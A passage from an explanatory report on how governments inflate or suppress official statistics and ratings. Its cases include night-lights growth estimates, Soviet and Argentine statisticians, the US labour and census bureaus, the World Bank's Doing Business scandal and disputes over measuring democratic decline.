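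Critics have also disputed the freedom score, accusing Freedom House of favouring countries with close ties to the United States. The result held when Martinez repeated the analysis with three other classifications, including Polity IV. A government that fools the raters into scoring it as freer would shrink the measured gap, because its inflated growth would count towards the freer group. Raters could widen the gap if they marked a government down because they already distrusted its statistics.

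A result like this can also depend on a handful of unusual cases. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found that deleting 110 carefully chosen observations out of 3,895, or 2.8 percent, would reverse Martinez's conclusion. They also proved that deleting 0.7 percent or less could not. Martinez's result is therefore sturdier than the many influential economic studies that other researchers have overturned by deleting under 0.5 percent of the data. Still, 110 observations is only as many as five countries supply over the whole period.

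Other work since 2022 has mostly built on the estimate instead of testing it. An unsigned automated re-run titled *Martinez (2022)* reproduced the main coefficient almost exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but not the interpretation. Alvarez (2024) used GDP figures corrected with night lights to study economic freedom, and found an effect on income levels 1.1 to 1.62 times as large as the usual estimates. If Martinez is wrong about the size of the exaggeration, the error will carry over into research that uses the estimate.

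### Do democracies do it too?

In *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019), Chan, Frey and colleagues examined whether governments benefit politically from overstating growth. They used data on night-time lights from 132 countries between 1992 and 2008, and estimated a separate elasticity between lights and GDP for each country from the start. They treated reported growth above what a country's lights predicted as possible overstatement, and compared it with ratings of the government's popularity.

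In democracies, unexplained growth tended to come before a rise in the government's popularity. There was no sign that changes in popularity came before inflated figures. In the World Values Survey, people say how they would vote if there were an election tomorrow. A 1 percent overstatement of growth preceded a gain of about half a percentage point in the share who intended to vote for the governing party.

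That last figure rests on only 89 observations. A more basic problem is that unexplained growth is any growth not reflected in the lights, and some of it is real. If a country's software firms have a good year, GDP rises, the lights barely change, and voters may well reward the government for their higher pay. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish cause. Their results on institutions are easier to explain by manipulation. Among democracies, those with less corruption and better bureaucracies had smaller gaps between reported growth and lights, and it's not obvious why real growth would produce that pattern.

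Chan and colleagues found no link between overstatement and popularity in autocracies. This does not contradict Martinez, because the two methods are prone to opposite errors. Martinez's main regression can count a real peculiarity of a country as exaggeration, while Chan and colleagues' method can miss exaggeration that is steady. If a dictator inflates growth by a third every year, the inflation becomes part of that country's elasticity and does not appear in the results. An autocracy could therefore be exaggerating more than the stricter methods suggest.

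### When officials deceive their own government

None of these methods shows who inflated the figure, which may have been wrong before it reached the capital. Martinez cites a 2016 finding by the political scientist Jeremy Wallace that officials in China's provinces exaggerate the growth they report to the national government. Martinez thinks this bottom-up pattern is unique to China.

Those officials had a motive to inflate growth because higher levels of government in China appoint and promote local officials partly on economic growth. They also had the means, because local governments calculated their own GDP until 2020. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared reported GDP with night-time lights in 292 Chinese cities from 2011 to 2019 and found that the cities overstated their growth by an average of 2.3 percentage points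 a year. Gibson and his co-authors found that lights track local growth weakly, but Wang and colleagues got the same average when they used the central government's national GDP as the benchmark.

They also studied what happened when city governments began publishing on the social media platform WeChat. Overstatement fell where residents often sued the government or wrote to its message boards, and rose where they rarely did either. Posts with specific economic data were associated with less exaggeration, and promotional posts without data with more. Publishing figures seems to reduce overstatement only where somebody is ready to challenge them.

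The worst known case came in 1958, during Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. Mao had so much power over local officials that they were afraid to tell him his farming targets were impossible. They invented bigger harvests instead, and each level of the bureaucracy exaggerated the figures further. According to Chan and colleagues, the reported grain harvest was 50 percent above the real one. Relying on this figure, the government sold millions of tons of rice abroad, and around 30 million people died in the famine that followed.

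In June 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's discipline authorities published three cases of local governments faking their achievements. *Just how far are China's local officials going* (Wei, 2026) reports that the city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan, about $417 million. The city had given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. It then put a price on the plots, the companies paid, the finance department booked the money as revenue, and the city returned the money to the companies as compensation for land. One plot went through this process as many as 18 times. Because the companies did make the payments, an auditor who checked only whether the money had arrived would not have detected the scheme.

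Officials in Jiuquan, Gansu province, labelled a landscaping project as flood and pollution control to obtain 56 million yuan from special treasury bonds. The third case, in Zhejiang, involved hidden debt. All three cases concern public finances rather than GDP, and the party chose which cases to publicise during a campaign about how officials should pursue achievements. The cases show how local officials deceive the central government, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

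China's leaders have long known about the problem. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province publicly admitted that local governments there had falsified their fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. In 2007, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, then Liaoning's party secretary and later China's prime minister, said with a smile that GDP figures were "for reference only". He preferred to look at indicators such as electricity use.

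## What happens when a government controls or silences its statistical office?

A government that controls its statistical office can punish the statisticians, change how they calculate a figure, stop publication, or issue political claims in the office's name. These actions don't always make the published figures false. Greece prosecuted a statistician whose figures were accurate. The United States dismissed its labour statistics chief, and there has been no sign since that anyone has altered the jobs numbers. But the Soviet and Argentine governments removed statisticians and then got numbers they preferred.

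Dismissals and arrests are often public, but they show only that someone disliked a figure. A political claim can also appear under a trustworthy statistical office's name while the office's regular figures remain accurate.

### The Soviet census of 1937

Joseph Stalin told a party congress in January 1934 that the Soviet population had reached 168 million, and late in 1935 he said it was growing by three million a year. By those figures, a census in January 1937 should have found nearly 180 million people, but the statisticians counted 162 million.

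Many of the missing people had died in the famine of 1932 and 1933, often without any official record. In Kiev in 1933, street cleaners collected 9,472 bodies, but the authorities registered only 3,991 of these deaths. The census found half a million fewer people in Ukraine than in 1926, and almost a million fewer in Kazakhstan. Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistical office, ordered recounts wherever enumerators might have missed somebody, but they found only 4,887 more people in 25,000 settlements. Stalin had also added a question on religion, apparently expecting most people to call themselves atheists, but about 57 percent of those who answered said they were religious.

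In March 1937, the month Stalin received the result, police arrested four leading census statisticians, and they later arrested Kraval and most of the regional directors. The authorities shot Kraval and the head of the census bureau, Olimpiy Kvitkin. Mikhail Kurman, who headed the population section, survived years in labour camps. Police soon arrested many of the replacements too. In September the government declared the census invalid, and the party newspaper *Pravda* later blamed the low count on "enemies of the people".

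The next census, in 1939, had no question on religion and reported 170.6 million people, the same figure Stalin gave a party congress that year. Historians think officials had added 0.5 to 1.5 million people, less than 1 percent of the total. Stalin had also lowered his own claims about population growth. He told the congress that some planning officials had believed the population was growing by three to four million a year and called this "a fantasy or worse", although he had earlier given the figure of three million himself.

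### Argentina's inflation figures, 2007 to 2015

In early 2007 Argentina's commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, pressed the national statistics institute for the list of shops its price collectors visited. When the statisticians refused, the government replaced Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index. For the next eight years, official inflation stayed far below private estimates.

The economist Alberto Cavallo checked the index against prices that the government did not collect. For *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he used software to record prices from the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Argentina, the online prices rose by about 20 percent a year, while the official index rose by about 8 percent. Over the whole period, the online prices rose by nearly 90 percent and the official index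 by about 30 percent.

Cavallo's online indexes, based on supermarket prices, came close to the official ones in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but not in Argentina. Supermarket websites don't list rents or bus fares, so an online index could differ from an honest official one. But those omissions probably don't explain why the two diverged only in Argentina, and only after the government had replaced the head of the official index.

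The government had a financial motive as well as a political one, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with official inflation. A low index also lowered the official poverty line, and the published poverty rate fell below 5 percent before the institute stopped publishing it. In 2011 the government began fining private economists who published higher inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress responded by publishing an average of the private estimates, because parliamentary immunity protected them from fines.

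The International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina over its data in 2013, but the false figures continued until a new government took office in December 2015. The new government suspended the index and introduced a new one in 2016. Cavallo's evidence had exposed the problem years earlier, but the previous government did not correct it.

### Venezuela stops publishing

Cavallo found no sign that Venezuela was falsifying its price index before 2011. When the economy collapsed a few years later, the government withheld the figures instead. The central bank stopped publishing regular data on inflation and economic output in early 2016 and did not resume until May 2019. The new figures showed that prices had risen by about 130,000 percent in 2018 and that the economy had shrunk by roughly half since 2013.

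While Venezuela's central bank was not publishing inflation figures, the opposition-controlled National Assembly compiled its own price index, which put inflation in 2018 at about 1.7 million percent. That is roughly 125 percent a month, compared with 82 percent in the central bank's figures. The Assembly had political motives, and prices are hard to measure when they double every few weeks, so the gap doesn't prove that the bank was lying. But outsiders could not trust the bank's figures just because it had finally published them.

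In May 2017 Venezuela's health ministry published data for the first time in nearly two years, showing that infant deaths had risen by 30 percent in 2016 and maternal deaths by 65 percent. President Nicolás Maduro dismissed the health minister within days as punishment for the release. Missing data can be a warning sign, but nobody could have worked out these increases from the gap alone.

### Greece prosecutes its chief statistician

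Greek governments misreported the country's budget deficit for years before its debt crisis. In 2010 Greece set up a more independent statistical authority and hired Andreas Georgiou, an IMF economist, to run it. That November he raised the estimate of the 2009 deficit from 13.6 to 15.4 percent of GDP. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, accepted the new figure and dropped the formal reservations it had attached to earlier Greek data.

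Greek prosecutors charged Georgiou with inflating the deficit. His accusers said the inflated figure had cost Greece 171 billion euros by justifying harsher austerity. The first international bailout, with its austerity conditions, came before his appointment. Courts and investigators repeatedly cleared him of inflating the deficit, but senior prosecutors kept reviving the charge.

In 2017 a court convicted him of a different offence, publishing the revised deficit without a vote by the authority's board, and gave him a suspended sentence of two years. European statistical standards make the head of the office solely responsible for the decision to publish, so that deficit figures are not subject to a vote. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial.

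Greece's figures remained reliable throughout the prosecution, partly because Eurostat could check them. The prosecution was not evidence of bad statistics, but it weakened later statisticians' incentive to report accurately, because it showed them that an accurate figure could lead to years in court.

### The dismissal of America's labour statistics chief

On 1 August 2025 President Donald Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes America's monthly jobs and inflation figures. That day's jobs report showed unexpectedly weak hiring in July and greatly reduced the estimates for the previous two months. Trump called the report "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. Mutikani (2026) notes in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that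 he gave no evidence of manipulation.

Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A longtime deputy ran the bureau until August 2026, when the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015.

Mutikani found no pattern of reports becoming more flattering to the president after the firing, as they should have if it had frightened the statisticians into pleasing him. The bureau reported job losses in several months and, more recently, a jump in inflation. Hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. Frightened statisticians could still shade the figures slightly, but they would be unlikely to repeat what got their last head fired.

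The bureau did publish less, mostly for lack of money and staff. It cut the sample of prices behind the inflation rate and dropped about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown stopped it from collecting the October 2025 household survey, so for the first time it could not publish an unemployment rate. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Unlike in Venezuela, the bureau kept publishing bad news, and the public explanations for these gaps did not depend on what the missing figures would have shown. But a smaller sample makes the figures less accurate whatever the reason, and large errors, even honest ones, make it easier to accuse the next commissioner of rigging them.

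### The Census Bureau's report on noncitizen voting

On 18 August 2026 the Census Bureau published *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis*, a seven-page report that named no authors. It analysed the records of over 128 million voters and put the number of noncitizens who had voted in the 2020 presidential election at more than 24,000. Trump, who lost that election, said the report proved that he had won it.

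Career staff did not do the analysis, according to a bureau employee quoted anonymously in NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026). The employee said the team included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. The House Oversight Democrats (2026), Trump's political opponents, said the bureau had hired these people under a law that lets outsiders work temporarily for the federal government. Neither the bureau nor the think tank answered NPR's questions, so the account of who wrote the report comes from unnamed insiders.

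The method had three steps:

1. The team took a commercial file of voters from a company called DataClear, and the bureau's software matched each voter to an anonymous personal key. The software uses Social Security numbers where it has them. Otherwise it relies on name, date of birth, sex and address. DataClear's president said that the company's file had no Social Security numbers.
2. The team looked for voters whose key also appeared in a federal record of noncitizens, such as a list of green cards or visas.
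3. It removed everyone with evidence of citizenship by election day, including about 63,800 former green-card holders who had become citizens. It counted everyone left as a noncitizen voter.

The final count could include citizens who were mistakenly matched with noncitizens with similar names and birth dates, or who lacked paperwork. Gabriel Sterling, who helped investigate noncitizen voting in Georgia, pointed out that children can become citizens automatically when their parents do, and that many never file anything to record it.

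The 24,000 people are about one in 5,300 of the voters analysed, so misclassifying that share of citizens would produce the whole figure even if no noncitizen had voted. Richer (2026), in *The Census Bureau’s Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, quotes the law professor Justin Levitt, who observed that most of the false-match rates in a paper the report cites are higher than one in 5,300. Those rates don't prove the figure wrong, because they come from other datasets and a false match matters here only if it links a citizen's vote to a noncitizen's record. But the report gives no error rate of its own, so nobody can tell how many of the 24,000 were noncitizens who voted.

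State audits suggest that the bureau's counts of noncitizen voters are much too high. Richer, a former Arizona election official, cites a Michigan review that found 15 noncitizens who voted in November 2024, while the bureau counted 600 in the state in 2020. Utah checked its 2.1 million registered voters and found 13 noncitizens who had voted since 2018, while the bureau counted 100 in 2020 alone. The comparisons are imperfect, since the Michigan review covers a different election and Utah's may miss people who have since left the rolls, but the differences are very large.

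Even if every one of the 24,000 was a noncitizen, they could not have changed the result. Joe Biden's margins in the closest states that he won were far larger than the number of noncitizen voters that the bureau reported there:

| State | Biden's margin in 2020 | Noncitizen voters, according to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 10,457 | 1,100 |
| Georgia | 11,779 | 400 |
| Wisconsin | 20,682 | 500 |
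| Nevada | 33,596 | 250 |

Trump predicted that the total would "explode" once the bureau had checked the 32 million voter records it described as still to be analysed. At the rate found so far, those records would add about 6,000 people. The report's appendix also shows that the DataClear file contains only 146.7 million voters. Subtracting the 128 million already analysed leaves at most about 19 million, so some 13 million of the records still to be analysed are not in the file.

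To justify the report, the bureau says that Congress has let it publish information on crime since 1902, and that its collection of government records makes it "uniquely capable" of measuring election crime. The House Oversight Democrats reply that the law covers information collected in the census held every ten years and does not let the bureau merge outside databases. The American Statistical Association (2026) called on the bureau to renounce the report. The association cited a law requiring objective statistics, which Trump signed in 2019, and the bureau's own rule that it must publish the documentation needed to replicate its work.

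### The Commerce Department drops its ban on political interference

The Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, revised its scientific integrity policy without announcing the change. The new version took effect on 19 August 2026, the day after the voting report came out. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) found that it omits two passages from the previous version, which the department had adopted days before Trump returned to office in January 2025. One banned interference in data collection and analysis without scientific justification, and the other protected findings from being "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes".

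The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) still requires honesty and objectivity, and it still forbids staff, including political appointees, from fabricating data, or from changing or omitting results in ways that make the record inaccurate. But an official who delays an embarrassing report until after an election, or tells statisticians to use the more flattering of two defensible methods, may not have falsified anything. The deleted wording covered this subtler manipulation, which Aragão and Linsi found to be more common than plain lies.

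The new policy also gives political leaders more influence over some complaints. If an agency doesn't have its own procedure, an officer who reports to the deputy secretary decides whether to investigate, chooses the five-member committee and makes the final ruling. Complaints about people working directly under the secretary or deputy secretary go to the department's inspector general instead.

The Department of Commerce says it based the revision on Trump's May 2025 executive order on "gold standard science". It describes the order's aim as rebuilding public trust by requiring rigorous, transparent and reproducible research. This explains why the department rewrote the policy, but not why it removed the ban on political interference, since the ban is compatible with those aims. The department's spokespeople did not reply when NPR asked for comment.

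Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, told NPR that the change "eliminates the guardrails against political interference". Robert Santos, who led the bureau under President Biden, thought the department might have been changing its rules to match what it had just done. The timing fits his suggestion, but no document or witness has confirmed it. The department has removed one layer of protection, but a separate federal regulation still requires statistical agencies to be free from undue influence.

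### Are the regular figures still reliable?

In *The Rules Changed. The Numbers Didn’t*, the economist Wolfers (2026) argues that official figures remain trustworthy so far because there is "absolutely no evidence they're fake". His one exception is the voting report, which he calls a lie. Wolfers is as angry about the new policy as other critics, but he thinks it makes future propaganda possible and doesn't cast doubt on the figures already published. He also expects career staff to keep doing their jobs. The journalist Rampell, in *Trump’s War on Reality Comes for the Census*, wrote that people asked every week whether they could still trust federal data, and that "up until now" the answer had always been yes.

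Wolfers's judgement fits the evidence on jobs and inflation, but his confidence in the staff is its weakest part, because the government can replace them. Schneider (2026), in *Trump appointees push out longtime Census Bureau leader*, reported in November that political appointees had removed Donna Daily, who had worked at the bureau for more than 35 years and ran the American Community Survey, the country's largest population survey. An unnamed insider described friction between Daily and the appointees, but this does not show that anyone had asked Daily to alter a figure. The administration has also intervened in the bureau's methods. In June it banned a technique that the bureau used to protect people's privacy, and the ban delayed new estimates from the same survey.

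Good news from a statistical office becomes weaker evidence once the office loses a safeguard, even if its current figures are still accurate. A strong jobs report is good evidence of a strong economy when statisticians are protected, but it needs an independent check if officials can punish them for weak reports. A weak report remains credible, since nobody in power wanted it.

How much a government's control of its statistical office matters depends on whether there is an independent source to check the official figures against. Prices on supermarket websites can expose a false inflation rate, and satellite images of night lights can cast doubt on a growth rate. Wolfers suggests that the Bureau of Labor Statistics may also have fared better than the Census Bureau because its monthly releases attract so much attention, or because a senator on the relevant committee was willing to defend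 it.

Nobody outside government can repeat a census of more than 300 million people. The 2030 census will determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives and help guide about $1.5 trillion a year in federal spending. The Census Bureau normally checks its count with a follow-up survey and an independent estimate based on demographic records. According to the House Oversight Democrats, a political appointee now runs the project that evaluates census quality, and at least six people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute have joined it.

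## Can governments manipulate the ratings that outsiders give them?

Governments can manipulate the ratings that outsiders give them. The best-documented case took place inside the World Bank, where staff altered data in 2017 to raise China's place in a well-known ranking. At the time, the Bank needed China's support for a capital increase. Ratings that combine many sources are harder to manipulate this way, but a government can still mislead or frighten the people whose opinions the ratings rely on.

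### Facts and judgements

Rating organisations use facts that anyone can check, such as whether a country has an anti-corruption law or how often its leader changes. They also use judgements, either from experts who score a country or from citizens and company managers who answer surveys.

A government can game ratings based on countable facts by changing only what outsiders count. It can pass a law and never enforce it. A president can hand the office to a loyal successor and keep giving the orders, so that outsiders record a change of leader. Rulers can also rig elections. *Doing Business*, an outside review of the World Bank's ranking (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), reports that some countries adjusted minor technical rules because this might raise their rank with little effort.

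A government can't change people's judgements by decree, so it has to influence the people who make them. World Bank staff told Alfaro and colleagues that they believed officials in several countries had instructed the Bank's local experts how to answer. An expert who fears retaliation may give a flattering answer without being instructed to. Citizens can be afraid too, or they may believe propaganda, as Guriev and Treisman's survey evidence on press freedom suggests.

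### What happened to Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 countries on how easy their regulations were for small and medium-sized domestic companies. Local lawyers, accountants and other professionals estimated what a hypothetical firm would face if it obeyed every rule. At first, lighter regulation meant a better score, but the Bank later also gave credit for some useful rules, such as building safety controls. The Bank often relied on only one or two experts per topic in each country.

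The World Bank's Doing Business ranking did not measure concentrated power, but governments cared about it a great deal. Beaumont and Sending note that Russia and India set official targets for their rank. A few changes to the data were enough to alter a country's rank. The law firm WilmerHale later traced these changes for the Bank, reviewing 80,000 documents and interviewing more than three dozen current and former employees (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*).

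From at least May 2017, Chinese officials complained that their rank of 78th in the World Bank's Doing Business report ignored their reforms. That October, the report's team calculated the ranks for the 2018 edition, and China had fallen to 85th because countries near it had improved faster. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added data from Hong Kong, which was ranked separately at 5th. The change would have raised China to 70th.

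Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that idea for political reasons. She asked the team to test using only the better-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, but this would have raised other countries too. Her adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report, then worked with the team's leaders to find individual data points they could defend changing. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about its effect, so the team could justify giving China more credit, and no other country had the same law. Three such changes put China back at 78th.

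A draft list of the most improved economies for the 2020 edition put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second, and Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. A staff member went to Jordan and found its data correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that the ranking covered. Machen and colleagues concluded that the change was probably meant to reward Saudi Arabia for its importance to the Bank, including its advisory contracts.

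| Country and edition | What staff changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Data on starting a business, lenders' legal rights and taxes | 78th instead of 85th |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Data on lenders' legal rights and the time needed to comply with value added tax | Most improved economy, ahead of Jordan |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | Tax data, to match the change for Saudi Arabia's similar system | No change in overall rank |
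| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Three reforms left out | Dropped from the ten most improved |

Azerbaijan's case is unusual because Djankov said he was trying to stop manipulation. He suspected that the Azerbaijani government had influenced the local experts. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but he still ordered it to leave out three. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower the country's score. The Bank had no written rule against either step, so he could use his power to discount suspicious data to choose a result.

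Members of the team reported all of this in June 2020, after Djankov had left. No outsider had discovered it. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, found that nine of the 15 staff interviewed had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so. Staff had made 112 late changes across three editions. Nine of these changes lacked a properly documented reason, and the team had reported the same nine. Someone who had looked for unexplained late changes could have found the three for China more than two years before the team reported them.

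### Who disputed the findings, and why the ranking ended

Georgieva was head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time WilmerHale reported. In a statement published by the IMF (2021), she said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The Fund's board met eight times on the matter and, according to MercoPress (2021), decided that the information it had reviewed "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly. She stayed in office, but the board did not find that the Chinese data had been sound.

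Djankov denied revising the 2018 edition. Machen and colleagues did not believe him, because emails showed him approving the changes and the Bank's entry records showed he was in Washington when he said he had mostly been in London. Kim suggested that his aides might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction to improve it. The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered any illegitimate change, and they stressed that they were not accusing Chinese officials of inappropriate conduct. So a government could benefit from false data without falsifying anything, because Bank officials had their own reasons to please it.

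The Bank corrected the rankings in December 2020 and still planned to publish the next edition, but it ended the report in September 2021, the day it released WilmerHale's findings. The World Bank (2021) said it based the decision on all the reviews and audits so far, and mentioned ethical questions staff had raised about colleagues and former board officials. WilmerHale was still investigating staff misconduct, and the Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021) noted that the results of that investigation would go to the Bank's human resources department, not its board.

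Alfaro and colleagues had wanted to keep the data but drop the overall ranking, which they thought invited interference. They also wanted the World Bank to survey real companies, publish the raw answers with names removed, and stop selling advice on how to score better.

Its successor, *Business Ready*, adopts at least the first of these remedies. It draws on surveys of company managers, which the Bank has expanded to cover nearly every country every three years. A government would find it harder to coach a large sample of managers than one or two lawyers. Managers can also describe how officials apply the rules, which questions about a hypothetical firm cannot reveal. But surveys every three years will be slow to pick up a sudden change, and managers who fear the government may not answer honestly.

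### Do perceptions resist gaming?

The World Bank also publishes the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which give more than 200 economies separate scores for six aspects of governance, including corruption and the rule of law. The scores combine 35 sources, all based on the perceptions of experts, households or companies. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024) wrote in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* that perceptions "are not susceptible to 'gaming'". By "gaming" they meant reforms aimed narrowly at a measure.

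In that narrow sense they are mostly right. If the president of Halvia, the invented country from earlier, sets up an anti-corruption commission, the country's score on a checklist of institutions rises the same day, but managers who still have to pay bribes will notice no difference. Combining sources also makes a rating harder to manipulate. If a score is the plain average of ten sources and a government persuades one of them to add 20 points, the score rises by only two points.

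Averaging does not help when all ten sources rely on the same false statistics. Kaufmann and Kraay looked for errors shared across sources and found no clear evidence of them, but an error that every source shares is very hard to tell from the truth. They also acknowledge that people may not answer surveys candidly, particularly where governance is weak. They think experts are less likely to do this, but many live in the countries or regions they rate and could face the same pressure as the Bank's local experts did.

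A revised method took effect in December 2025, and the claim about gaming became more modest. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) says only that perceptions are "less susceptible" to targeted gaming than purely legal indicators, which is easier to defend.

The revision also excludes any source that a national government produces alone, which removed one American source and one French one. This guards against a government rating other countries to suit its foreign policy, but it does little to stop a government from improving its own rating. Ratings by development banks remain, including the World Bank's own, and the *Doing Business* affair showed that a bank can come under pressure from the countries it rates. As a safeguard, the Bank publishes the data and code behind the indicators so that outsiders can repeat the calculation, whereas it never released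 the raw survey data behind *Doing Business*.

The Bank also removed 27 political indicators, a change that matters more for tracking concentrated power. It found too little evidence that they affected economic development, or judged them too vague or outside a government's control. The removed indicators included measures of the freedom to assemble and form associations. Jiang and colleagues report that, for each of the two affected scores, the versions with and without the removed indicators have a correlation of 0.99. But countries differ so much from one another that the correlation could be this high even if the removal greatly changed the score of a country that had just banned protests.

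The new method also lets the world average change. The old method set it to zero every year, so a country's score showed its position relative to others, and a decline shared by every country would not have shown up in the scores. Kaufmann and Kraay defended this by reporting that they found no significant global trend in their sources.

### Is democracy declining, or are experts getting gloomier?

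Some of the best-known expert ratings show a global decline in democracy. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that collects scores from country experts, found that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, up from 11 in 2003. According to Science News' *Is U.S. democracy in decline?*, V-Dem also found that the share of the world's people living in autocracies had risen from 50 percent to more than 70 percent. That share can jump when a single populous country is reclassified as an autocracy.

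In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) questioned the reported global decline in democracy. They examined indicators that need little judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a decline over the previous decade. They considered two explanations for the difference between these indicators and the reported trend.

One possibility is that the experts' standards have changed. After years of news about democracy in danger, an expert may mark a country down for something they would have ignored in 2005. Little and Meng pointed out that many of the experts are based in the United States, where they may hear the same warnings from the same media. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, replied for Freedom House that most of its analysts are not based there. Analysts living elsewhere would still be exposed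 to international news, though.

The second explanation is that rulers have changed their methods. A ruler who knows that outsiders count jailed journalists can use tax inspections to bankrupt a newspaper instead of jailing its staff. The count stays flat, while an expert sees that the press has lost its freedom. Guriev and Treisman's account of modern autocrats, who hide violence and hold elections, makes this explanation plausible. The explanation's weakness is that flat counts can never refute it. Little and Meng accept that they cannot rule it out, but say existing evidence does not justify the claim that democracy is declining only in ways that take judgement to detect.

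In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, a group that includes several of V-Dem's leaders, replied that every measure of democracy has to balance how much of the concept it covers against the risk of bias. Countable facts reduce bias but leave out much of what makes an election or a court meaningful. They also objected to gaps in Little and Meng's data and to the results it gave for particular countries. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng answered that everyone in the debate agrees that democracy is eroding in at least some countries; the disagreement is about the world average.

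A later test, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), partly supported both sides. It used observable facts to predict the scores in three well-known democracy indices. The predicted scores declined somewhat, but later and less than some of the original indices did. Freedom House's ratings differed most from the observable facts. This is evidence that some ratings exaggerate the decline. But if rulers keep the observable facts looking democratic while weakening democracy in other ways, a method that relies on those facts will understate the decline.

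Replacing the experts with AI has not settled the question either. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) had two language models score countries on V-Dem's indicators. Their scores mostly matched the experts', but where they differed, one model was consistently too pessimistic and the other consistently too generous. The models were presumably trained on much of the news and scholarship that the experts read, so they are not an independent check.

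On this evidence, a modest global decline seems more likely than either a collapse or no change at all. Better evidence would come from tests on which the two explanations disagree:

| Test | If experts have become gloomier | If rulers protect the countable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts score the same past year again | Later scores are lower | Scores stay about the same |
| Experts score descriptions that hide the country and date | Much of the decline disappears | The decline remains |
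| Researchers compare countries | Ratings fall even where governments have done nothing new | Ratings fall mainly where rulers are removing constraints |
| Researchers wait for archives, trials or defectors | Little turns up to justify the lower ratings | Records show hidden pressure on courts, media or rivals |

Knutsen and colleagues ran a version of the first test by comparing scores across successive editions of V-Dem's data. Even that test is imperfect, because an expert may lower a country's score for 2012 after becoming more pessimistic or after learning something the government hid at the time. To tell which, researchers would need to ask the experts what new facts, if any, led them to change each score.

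Records of individual events could help with the third test. Democratic Erosion (2024), a guide to the available data, recommends them for tracing how erosion and resistance unfold in practice. A researcher could check whether a lower rating followed the dismissal of a judge or a tax raid on a newspaper, or only bad news from other countries. These records depend on someone reporting the event, so they would be least complete in the countries where rulers hide the most.

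## How do rulers fake competitive elections, and how is it detected?

Rulers fake competitive elections by controlling who can run and vote, by falsifying the count, or both. Statistical tests can often detect a false count, because officials who invent results leave patterns that real voters almost never produce. These tests can't detect restrictions on who can run or vote, such as the jailing of the strongest candidate. Observers can notice both problems, but only where they are present and willing to report what they see.

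Official results can greatly overstate a ruling party's share of the vote. Russia's ruling party, United Russia, officially won 58 percent of the party vote in September 2026. Independent analysts put its real share at 34 to 35 percent, according to Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026).

### Why hold an election you don't intend to lose?

In 1958 Cuba's government offered to admit foreign election observers, and nobody would send any. By 2006 foreign observers monitored more than 80 percent of the world's elections, including some held by rulers who were plainly cheating, such as Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe.

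Hyde, in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, explains why governments began inviting election observers by comparing leaders to people selling used cars. Foreign governments give aid, trade and memberships to countries they believe are democratic, but they can't easily tell which leaders are sincere about democracy. Sincere leaders began inviting observers to prove that they were, and others copied them. By the end of the 1990s, outsiders assumed that most governments that refused observers were hiding fraud. When Egypt refused them in 2005, critics dismissed its first presidential election open to opposition candidates before it took place. A ruler who intends to cheat must either refuse observers and look guilty, or invite them and risk being caught. Hyde finds that governments have kept inviting observers even as critical reports have become more common.

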